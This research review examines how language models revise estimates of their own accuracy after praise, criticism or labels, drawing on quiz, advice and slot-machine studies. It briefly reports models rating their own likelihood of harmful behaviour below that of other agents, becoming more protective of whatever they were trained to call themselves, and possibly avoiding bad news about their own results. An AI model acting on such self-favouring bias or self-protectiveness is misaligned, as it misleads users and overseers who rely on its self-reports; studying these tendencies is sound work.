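Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied unreliable feedback in *LADDER*, testing 18 models on 500 multiple-choice questions from 20 subjects, such as anatomy and formal logic. Each model had 50 conversations of 50 questions with a simulated user who was an expert in three of the subjects. They also asked for two estimates of the model's accuracy in each subject, one without any history and one based on a record of the questions and the user's replies.

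The table shows seven of the 18 models. The third column gives the direction of the error in estimates made without any history, and the last two columns give the average absolute error.

| Model | Accuracy | Estimate minus accuracy, no history (points) | Average error, no history (points) | Average error after reading feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | +25.1 | 33.0 | 26.8 |
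| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | +0.8 | 20.3 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | −22.5 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 90.7% | −23.3 | 28.1 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | −5.9 | 14.2 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | −68.2 | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| GLM-5 | 95.8% | −3.4 | 9.6 | 43.2 |

Without any history, 11 of the 18 models underestimated their accuracy and seven overestimated it. All ten models with accuracy above 88% underestimated it, while seven of the eight weaker models overestimated it. This doesn't show that strong models generally underestimate their accuracy, because a model that is right 95% of the time has little room to overestimate. On a harder set of questions, GPT-5.4 estimated that it would get 84% right and got 60%.

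DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have estimated its accuracy at about 25% in every subject, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. This mistaken estimate probably doesn't reflect a belief. On the harder set, its average estimate and its accuracy were both 86%.

Reading the feedback made the estimates worse for 15 of the 18 models, and the average error rose from 25 to 33 points. Yin and colleagues don't report the direction of the errors after feedback, but for some models it can be inferred from the size of the error. GLM-5 was correct about 96% of the time, so it could hardly have overestimated itself by more than 4 points on average. Nearly all of its 43-point error must therefore have been underestimation, and its estimates must have fallen by at least 30 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimates must have risen, since they were 68 points too low before the feedback and at most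 59 points too low afterwards.

GLM-5's fall may have come from answering near 50% wherever the replies were unclear, which is a simpler explanation than a strong reaction to criticism. If it had answered 50% for every subject, its average error would have been 46 points, close to the actual figure. Many replies were unclear because, outside their own subjects, the simulated users mostly asked follow-up questions or politely accepted the answer. When Qwen-Plus gave a wrong answer about how many Americans value a free press, the user thanked it and called the information reassuring.

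Even the experts' praise and criticism weren't equally reliable. Expert users confirmed 88% of GPT-5.5's right answers but corrected only 55% of its wrong ones, according to the researchers' word-matching rules, which missed many verdicts. The models weren't told these rates, so the conversations are realistic but provide no benchmark for how far an estimate should have moved.

### Mislabelled answers

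A more controlled test in *LADDER* replaced the conversations with labels marking each answer as right or wrong. Three models read these labels for 398 questions and estimated their accuracy by subject. In some conditions, the researchers deliberately made some of the labels wrong. The table compares the models' average errors, in percentage points, with those of a program that counted the labels.

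| Labels | GPT-5.5 | Counting | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Counting | Qwen2.5-7B | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 16.5 | 0 |
| 30% wrong for all answers | 28.5 | 28.2 | 24.0 | 21.7 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| More errors on wrong answers | 11.6 | 11.6 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 9.3 |
| More errors on right answers | 29.0 | 28.7 | 26.5 | 24.7 | 11.1 | 15.4 |

The 30% label noise greatly lowered GPT-5.5's estimate of its own accuracy, but not because of any bias. The counting errors imply that it got about 97% of these questions right. With 30% of the labels wrong, only about 69% of its answers are labeled right. A model that treats every label as correct will therefore underestimate its accuracy by about 28 points, which is almost exactly what GPT-5.5 did.

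The last two rows come closest in the study to separating praise from criticism. Yin and colleagues say that one condition changed labels only on wrong answers and the other only on right ones. That can't be correct for GPT-5.5, which had so few wrong answers that mislabelling 30% of them would change only about 1% of the labels, yet counting was off by 11.6 points. The numbers fit much better with another pair of conditions in the same paper, where 30% of the labels are wrong for one kind of answer and 10% for the other.

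On either reading, GPT-5.5 treated praise and criticism alike. If it had given praise 23% more weight, as the students in the original experiment did, its estimate with 30% noise would have been about 73% instead of 69%, and its error would have been about 4 points smaller than the error from counting. Its error was 0.3 points larger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also stayed close to the counts, but with half the labels missing and 30% noise, its error grew to 34 points, compared with 24 for counting.

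Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, did better than counting when the labels made it look worse than it was, and worse than counting when they were accurate. Estimates that were always somewhat too high would produce this pattern. But Qwen had overestimated itself by 25 points before seeing any feedback, so its estimates may just have stayed close to where they started. Its error also varied much less than the error from counting, which suggests that the labels had little effect on its estimates. These results could therefore arise without Qwen giving more weight to praise than to criticism.

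This test is closer to the full design than the conversations are, but its prompt didn't state how often the labels were right. The test also had no control in which the model read another system's labels. A strong model can tally "right" and "wrong", so its equal updating on good and bad news here may not carry over to feedback that it can't count.

### Advice that disagrees

News about a single answer can have a different effect from news about a whole test. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then told them what another model, with a stated accuracy, had answered. Opposing advice moved confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule requires, and supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. The study had no matching test on somebody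 else's answer.

This pessimism may not be about the self, since models reacted similarly to bad news about patients in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. It is also not obviously a failure to follow Bayes' rule, which models approximated well in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*.

### Learning from slot machines

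The best-known report of optimistic learning in a language model is *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had Claude 1.3, an early model, choose between pairs of slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. The model made 96 choices in four imaginary casinos and could see the results of its earlier choices. The researchers repeated this 50 times.

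The model never stated what it expected to win. The researchers inferred this from its choices by fitting a standard learning rule:

new value = old value + α · (payout − old value)

The learning rate α determines how far the expected value moves towards the latest payout. The researchers estimated separate rates for payouts above the expected value (0.87) and below it (0.10). Starting from an expected value of 25 cents, a win would raise it to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower it to 22.5. A machine that pays out half the time is worth 25 cents a play, but a learner with these rates would come to value it at about 45 cents on average. People in an earlier experiment with the same task showed a similar but weaker bias.

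In a second task, the model also saw what the other machine would have paid. For the machine it hadn't chosen, the asymmetry reversed, and the model learned more from disappointing results than from good ones. In both cases, it learned more from results that suggested it had chosen well.

A third task mixed the model's own choices with rounds in which, according to the prompt, "someone else played". The learning rates for the model's own choices were 0.35 and 0.08. A single rate best fitted the other player's rounds, with no sign of asymmetry. This result is the most relevant to a test of self-assessment because it suggests that changing "you" to "someone else" can change how a model learns from the same kind of outcome.

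Still, a payout is evidence about a machine, not about the model's ability. The inferred learning rates may also reflect a tendency to repeat choices. A model with this tendency will stay with a machine after a loss, and the fitted rule will treat this as a weak response to bad news. The same tendency could explain why the asymmetry reverses for unchosen machines and why the model learns equally from good and bad news in another player's rounds, where it had made no choice to repeat.

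*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) makes this explanation more plausible. It gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek two options that paid equally often. People split their choices almost evenly, but the models nearly always began with the option labelled X, and early wins then kept them there. Schubert and colleagues randomised the machines' letters and their order, so a preference for one letter or position can't account for their result. But a model can still keep repeating its first choice, whatever led to it.

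The asymmetry may also not be a mistake. Schubert and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch to win as much as possible in the same tasks, and the networks developed the same pattern of learning. Someone trying to earn money may do well to stick with a good machine after an unlucky loss, but a model that only has to estimate its own score gets no such benefit from ignoring bad news.

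### Later slot-machine studies

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) ran the first slot-machine task on 35 models as one of seven psychology experiments. Six of the seven well-known models it discusses in detail had a very strong optimism bias. The exception was text-bison, a version of Google's PaLM 2. This shows that the result wasn't peculiar to one Claude model, but it isn't an independent replication, because the two studies share authors and a method.

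The same seven models gave much more weight to the prior than to new evidence in a task about urns. They had appeared very responsive to good outcomes in the slot-machine game, so there is good reason not to treat a learning rate from such a game as an estimate of β_H.

In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on five slot-machine tasks. They mainly studied whether models judge a payout by its size or by how it compares with the alternative, and found that the models did both. When the prompt spelled out the comparison after each round, the share of best choices rose from 75% to 82% between machines the models had seen together, but fell from 77% to 73% between machines they hadn't.

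These results matter for the wording of a signal about rank, because models may learn differently from a comparison ("your score is in the top half") than from a raw score ("you got 14 of 20 right"), even when the two convey much the same information. None of the slot-machine studies tested this with a model's own scores.

### The nearest studies compared

In the table, "accuracy known" means that the model knew how often the message or outcome was right.

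| Study | What was signalled | Accuracy known? | About the model itself? | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, contracts | Whether its program passed the tests | Yes, but not how much one result says about the next task | Yes | Estimates fell in some models; responses to success and failure not separated |
| Barkan and colleagues, software problems | Nothing except its own progress | No | Yes | Confidence rose in the Claude Sonnet models and fell substantially only in GPT-4o |
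| Cash and colleagues | Nothing except its own attempt | No | Yes | Many models more overconfident afterwards |
| Yin and colleagues, conversations | A simulated user's replies | No | Yes | Estimates fell in some models and rose in others |
| Yin and colleagues, labels | "Right" or "wrong" for each answer | No | Yes | Praise and criticism weighted about equally by GPT-5.5; unclear for Qwen2.5-7B |
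| Kumaran and colleagues | Another model's agreement or disagreement | Yes | Only one answer | Disagreement counted for more |
| Schubert and colleagues | Slot-machine payouts | Yes, payouts were exact | Its choices, not its ability | Good outcomes counted for more; reversed for unchosen machines and absent for another player's rounds |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | Slot-machine payouts | Yes, payouts were exact | Its choices, not its ability | Good outcomes counted for more in almost all of the seven featured models |
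| *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* | A patient's decline or improvement | No | No | Decline counted for more |

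## Explaining an asymmetry once it is found

Suppose a model gives good news about its own quiz performance more weight than bad news, and this gap is larger than the one for another system's answers. The model may behave as if it valued a high opinion of itself. It may be copying how people write about success and failure, or using a manner that its developers rewarded in training. Or it may be following a general rule about evidence that the controls did not account for. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they predict different results in further tests.

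### A preference for a good self-image

Mobius and colleagues built a theory of why a person who values self-confidence would update the way their students did. The person has either high or low ability and receives a long series of signals about it. At some unknown moment, they must decide whether to pay for an opportunity that is worth 1 if their ability is high and nothing if it is low. They also enjoy believing that their ability is high, and a number α measures how much this matters to them compared with making the right decision. Before the first signal, they choose how much weight to give good and bad news, and they then apply Bayes' rule with those weights.

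If α is zero, the best choice is to be a perfect Bayesian, with β_H and β_L both equal to 1. If α is positive, some self-deception pays. Say the cost of the opportunity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A person of low ability who believes with probability m that their ability is high then gets

α · m/2 − m²/2.

The first term is the satisfaction, and the second is the average loss from paying for a worthless opportunity, which happens whenever the cost is below m. The total is highest when m is α/2, so a person with an α of 0.5 does best by believing there is a 25% chance that their ability is high, even though it is low.

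Asymmetry keeps a low-ability person's belief from drifting. With signals that are 75% accurate, that person gets bad news three times as often as good, so the two balance if good news counts three times as much. A person of high ability gets mostly good news and still becomes confident. But with asymmetry alone, a lucky run of good news could make the low-ability person very confident and lead to a serious mistake. Giving less weight to both kinds of news prevents these swings, which is why the theory also predicts conservatism. Conservatism without asymmetry wouldn't work either, because it would stop people of high ability from learning that their ability is high.

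In this example, the ratio of β_H to β_L approaches three as the number of signals grows. The students' ratio was 1.23, but they received only four signals, so this isn't a fair test of that prediction.

A language model has no obvious source of satisfaction, but its training could play a similar role. If developers reward both correct decisions and answers that make the model sound capable, the total reward has the same two parts as the person's. Training also fixes the model's habits before it receives any signals, much as the person chooses the weights at the start. A model could therefore act as the theory describes without feeling anything. Whether developers' rewards favour high self-estimates is unknown.

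The best evidence for something like a self-image comes from *Strangers to Themselves*. Models gave lower estimates of how often they would behave harmfully than of how often capable AI agents in general would, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a capability test, where a high score is flattering, naming the model raised the prediction instead. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating. Lehr and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash paired words like "me" with pleasant words even when the prompt gave them no identity.

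These results concern how favourably a model describes itself, not how it revises that description. In the theory, a person who will receive many more signals responds too little to all news, and least to bad news. In the nearest evidence on revision, the models that Kumaran and colleagues studied did the opposite, overreacting when another model disagreed with them.

The theory also predicts that people with low confidence may want to avoid the truth, which makes it easier to test. In the example, somebody would pay not to find out their ability if, halfway through a long series of signals, they put their chance of high ability below 25%, provided they had settled this policy in advance. Some students did bid to avoid learning their result, and the less confident ones were more likely to. An experimenter could offer a model its exact score just before it chooses between submitting its own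 answers and paying for someone else's. The score can only improve that choice. If the model often declined it, but accepted another system's score when deciding about that system's answers, arithmetic errors would be a poor explanation.

The other prediction is that self-deception should shrink when mistakes have worse consequences. If the decision mattered twice as much relative to the satisfaction, the best belief for the low-ability person would fall from 25% to 12.5%. If a model's gap stays the same whatever the stakes, and the model always accepts its own score, there is little reason to say it has a preference.

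### Copying people

Language models learn from text in which people boast, make excuses and take criticism badly, so they might reproduce a human bias without any stake in the result. If so, they should also show other well-documented forms of motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason toward a welcome conclusion.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested this with four political experiments originally run with 8,558 people. In one, people who read about an energy law moved towards their party's position if they learned which party supported the law and expected to have to justify their own party loyalty. The researchers gave the same materials to ten models from five developers and checked whether the models' average opinions varied across the conditions in the same way as people's had.

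The models' answers mostly didn't match people's. Missing answers ruled out 18 of the 40 possible comparisons between a model and a human study. Of the remaining 22, only three showed a significant positive correlation, and the highest was 0.53. The models' ratings of argument strength also matched people's poorly.

This result counts against the idea that models copy motivated reasoning wherever it would normally appear. But it is only modest evidence against imitation in the quiz experiment. The prompts gave the models no party membership, and so no reason to favor one conclusion, whereas the quiz messages at least concerned the model's own score. Many of the models were also old or small.

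Large models can imitate a biased reasoner when asked to. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, models acted as the court in historical London trials while following a rule stated in the prompt. When told to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted after the first round in 22% of cases when the evidence most favourable to the defence came first, and in 87% when the prosecution's best evidence did. These rates fell to 2.5% and 26% when it was told to pull each belief back towards a fixed reference point. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was much less consistent, with conviction rates of 31% and 47% under the Bayesian instruction.

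One of these rules is called "motivated updating", but it pulls beliefs towards the prior, not towards good news. The study therefore leaves open whether a model can follow an instruction to favour good news. Another rule weights the prior and the evidence separately, which makes it the updating equation with β_H and β_L equal. An experimenter could easily let these coefficients differ by telling a large model to use the students' values. If the analysis then recovered the gap between β_H and β_L, that would show the method can detect an asymmetry of that size.

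To test imitation, the experimenter can keep the quiz and signals the same but ask for a human character's estimate instead of the model's own. The model would continue either a student's diary from the day of the result or a third-person story about the same student. If models copy how people write about their own results, the gap should be at least as large in the diary as when the model judges itself, and smaller in the third-person story. A gap that appears only when the model judges itself would count against this explanation.

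### A manner learned in training

Developers train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Post-training that rewards cheerfulness might lead the model to accept praise readily and play down failure, while rewarding modesty might have the opposite effect.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, compared base models with their post-trained versions. They wrote 60 everyday scenarios, such as somebody taking an exam or starting a business, and asked for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. Their score is

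skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)), in percentage points.

A positive score counts as optimistic and a negative one as pessimistic. By this measure, all but two of the 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were optimistic. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points.

The score, however, is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so it counts success and failure in the same way and doesn't measure optimism. If an event has an even chance, a model that gives success 60% and failure 40% is too optimistic but scores zero. A model that gives both 60% scores +20, although it overestimates both equally. In the researchers' own breakdown, GPT-5.4-mini scored +13 and gave success an average of about 57% and failure about 56%, which they describe as inflation of both.

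The comparison is still useful because it shows that post-training can change a model's tendency to give high numbers, and in opposite directions for different developers. The ranking by mistakes would show whether this tendency explains an apparent bias towards good news. When a scenario stated the true probability, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared, so the tendency seems to matter only when a model has to form its own estimate. This is another reason not to use an urn with a stated prior as the only control.

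*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (October 2026) shows more directly that a trained manner can affect how a model handles its own knowledge. The researchers wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of somebody who believed they were capable, incapable, worthy, worthless, lovable or unlovable. For each belief, they trained separate copies of ten models on about 340 reactions. They used a questionnaire of 96 situations to measure how each copy explained events, what it noticed and how it coped. On the parts that the training hadn't covered, copies chose the reply matching their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

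The effects went beyond the questionnaire. In the models tested for this, copies trained to sound incapable answered about as many factual questions correctly as copies trained to sound capable. But when "I don't know" was an option, the incapable-sounding copies chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both copies could answer. They were also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong.

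The questionnaire also included questions about how the person would treat evidence against their belief, and the answers shifted towards the trained belief in every model. The main analysis excluded these answers because some of the training material contained similar questions. The study didn't test how the copies would respond to real evidence against the belief, so nobody knows whether a "capable" copy would discount a bad signal.

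Running the signal test on these copies would show whether a trained manner is enough to produce an asymmetry. It would be enough if the capable copy gave good news more weight and the incapable copy gave bad news more weight. The study also found that copies changed their judgements of other people by nearly as much as their judgements of themselves, even for a person who never appeared in the training. A bias that began with training on first-person remarks could therefore also affect the model's view of another system, and an experimenter using that system as a control would subtract most of the bias away.

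A gap of the same size before and after post-training would be the clearest evidence against this explanation.

### A general rule about evidence

Some biases do not depend on who the news is about. A model might, for example, raise its estimates more readily than it lowers them. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, signs of a patient's decline moved the estimate further than signs of improvement. Cho and Koshiyama found the opposite in a smaller test with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet. One sentence of favourable background, such as a founder's ten years in the industry, raised the estimate by 13 to 15 points, while an unfavourable sentence lowered it by 7 to 10. Neither study matched the strength of the evidence exactly, but a bias towards raising estimates would produce both results, because decline raised the estimate in the first study and good news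 raised it in the second.

The asymmetry could also come from a tendency to overreact to contradiction. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the model had just chosen an answer, so disagreement was both bad news and a challenge to its current view. The overreaction was no smaller when the researchers hid the model's first answer from it, so protecting a visible answer can't be the cause. Opposing advice had 2.6 times the correct effect when the answer was hidden, and 2.0 times when it was visible, after the researchers adjusted for the extra confidence that seeing it produced.

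The quiz experiment can separate the effect of bad news from that of contradiction by using priors on both sides of 50%. If a model's prior for being in the top half is 70%, bad news contradicts it, but if the prior is 30%, good news does. If the ratios from that experiment applied, β_H would be 1.1 and β_L 2.6 at a prior of 70%, and the two values would swap at 30%. A preference for good news would instead make β_H larger than β_L at both priors. On the plot of midpoints against priors, overreaction to contradiction would cause a sudden drop at 50%, whereas a preference for good news would raise the whole line.

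Such rules should affect news about another system as well, but the controls might fail to rule one out if the two conditions differ in layout. The answers are in the model's own turns of the conversation when it judges its own quiz, but they usually come from the user when it judges another system. A rule such as "stay consistent with what you wrote" would then apply only to the first condition, even though it has nothing to do with ability or self-image. It would resemble the habit of repeating choices that may explain the slot-machine results.

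Research on models' internal workings gives this idea some support. In *Slot Machines*, a study of how models keep track of characters, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B prompts describing eight people. They trained simple classifiers to read each person's character trait, such as patience or bravery, from the model's internal activity. The model stored the person under discussion separately from the person discussed just before.

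The researchers then had the user and the assistant take turns describing people, with each describing themselves once ("I wake at dawn without alarms"). The classifiers worked just as well on the self-descriptions as on the others, and from the same places. Two larger models showed no special treatment of self-descriptions either. In Qwen3-32B, however, part of the activity depended on whether the same speaker had introduced a character earlier. The model thus seems to record who said something without separately marking statements about itself.

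This evidence is limited because the self-descriptions in the prompt were invented, and a made-up habit of waking early may have little in common with a test result. Bogdan and Lindsey also found that models can store information without using it for a particular question, so information stored in similar ways may still be used differently.

The remedy is to vary the label and the position of the answers separately. In half the prompts, the model's own answers appear in a message from the user, and in the other half, another system's answers appear in the model's turns. If the gap depends on where the answers appear, the cause is a rule about the conversation. If it depends on the label "yours", wherever the answers appear, a general rule is a poor explanation.

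### Comparisons that separate the explanations

The table gives the most natural prediction of each explanation.

| Explanation | Base model and post-trained model | Assigned and true identity | Reasoning off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for a good self-image | Little gap until post-training rewards a high self-estimate | Gap follows the identity the model accepts | Gap remains, with excuses for bad news about itself |
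| Copying people | Gap in both | Gap follows the role, including human roles | Gap shrinks when the model calculates |
| Trained manner | Gap appears, grows or reverses after post-training, and differs between developers | Gap may stay with the true name if training used it | Tone remains, but the number may become correct |
| General rule | Gap usually in both | No difference if the layout is the same | Gap shrinks when the model calculates |

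None of these comparisons is decisive alone. A base model has no settled identity as an assistant, so the experimenter has to present the quiz as a document about an AI system and let the model continue it. Many replies may also be unusable. In Cho and Koshiyama's study, two of the Llama base models gave readable answers only about 60% of the time, and a Mistral one only 11%. If a gap appears only after post-training, it could reflect either a trained manner of answering or something like a preference. In that case, the most useful tests are those that check for information avoidance and those that raise the stakes.

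Experiments by Lehr and colleagues suggest that a model's favourable bias will follow the name it is assigned. An experimenter can also give a model an identity by training. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* trained five models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or its current running process. The statements contained no wishes or value judgements, but in 72 of 75 comparisons the models became more protective of whatever they had learned to call themselves. Training on descriptions can evidently produce a preference-like pattern, so a gap in updating that follows the assigned identity wouldn't show that the model already had a preference.

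Turning on reasoning is probably the least useful test for telling the explanations apart, because a strong model can correct almost any bias by applying the formula. The result would be more informative if the gap survived or grew. In *Strangers to Themselves*, reasoning left models' descriptions of themselves largely unchanged, though those questions had no formula to apply. If a model with reasoning turned on keeps finding grounds to doubt bad news about itself but accepts the same news about another system, its behaviour looks much like human rationalisation. The written reasoning may not be what produces the answer, so the experimenter should also check whether deleting the excuses from it changes the estimate.

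### Whether the motive matters

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that they establish a motive. β_H and β_L describe what a model does, and many processes could produce the same values. In the theory of optimal bias, researchers never observe α but infer it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The problem is worse for language models than for people, because a model has learned from many descriptions of proud and defensive people and can produce the signs of a motive without having one. Researchers who report such behaviour often agree. Lehr and colleagues, for example, call their finding self-love but add that it doesn't imply sentience or a human sense of self.

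This objection seems right, within limits. Behaviour could at most support the claim that the model acts across many tasks as if it valued a high estimate of itself. Even that claim would need more evidence than a gap between two coefficients. The model would also have to avoid unwelcome information, respond to the stakes, and do both only when the news is about itself.

The usual reply is that a stable bias about the self matters whatever causes it. For example, a model might have a β_H of 0.80 and a β_L of 0.60 and keep its prior in full. After ten good and ten bad signals, which should cancel exactly, its estimate of its own ability would rise from 50% to 90%. A user who relied on that estimate would be equally misled whether the cause was pride, imitation or a tendency to give high numbers.

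That reply is enough for deciding whether to trust the figure, but what to do about it depends on the cause. If the model merely favours high numbers, a user can ask for the chances of being in the top half and in the bottom half, subtract the second answer from 100%, and average the result with the first. If the bias comes from a manner the model learned in training, the developer has to change the training. If the model also avoids looking at its own bad results, correcting its percentages won't be enough, because the evidence behind them will already be one-sided.
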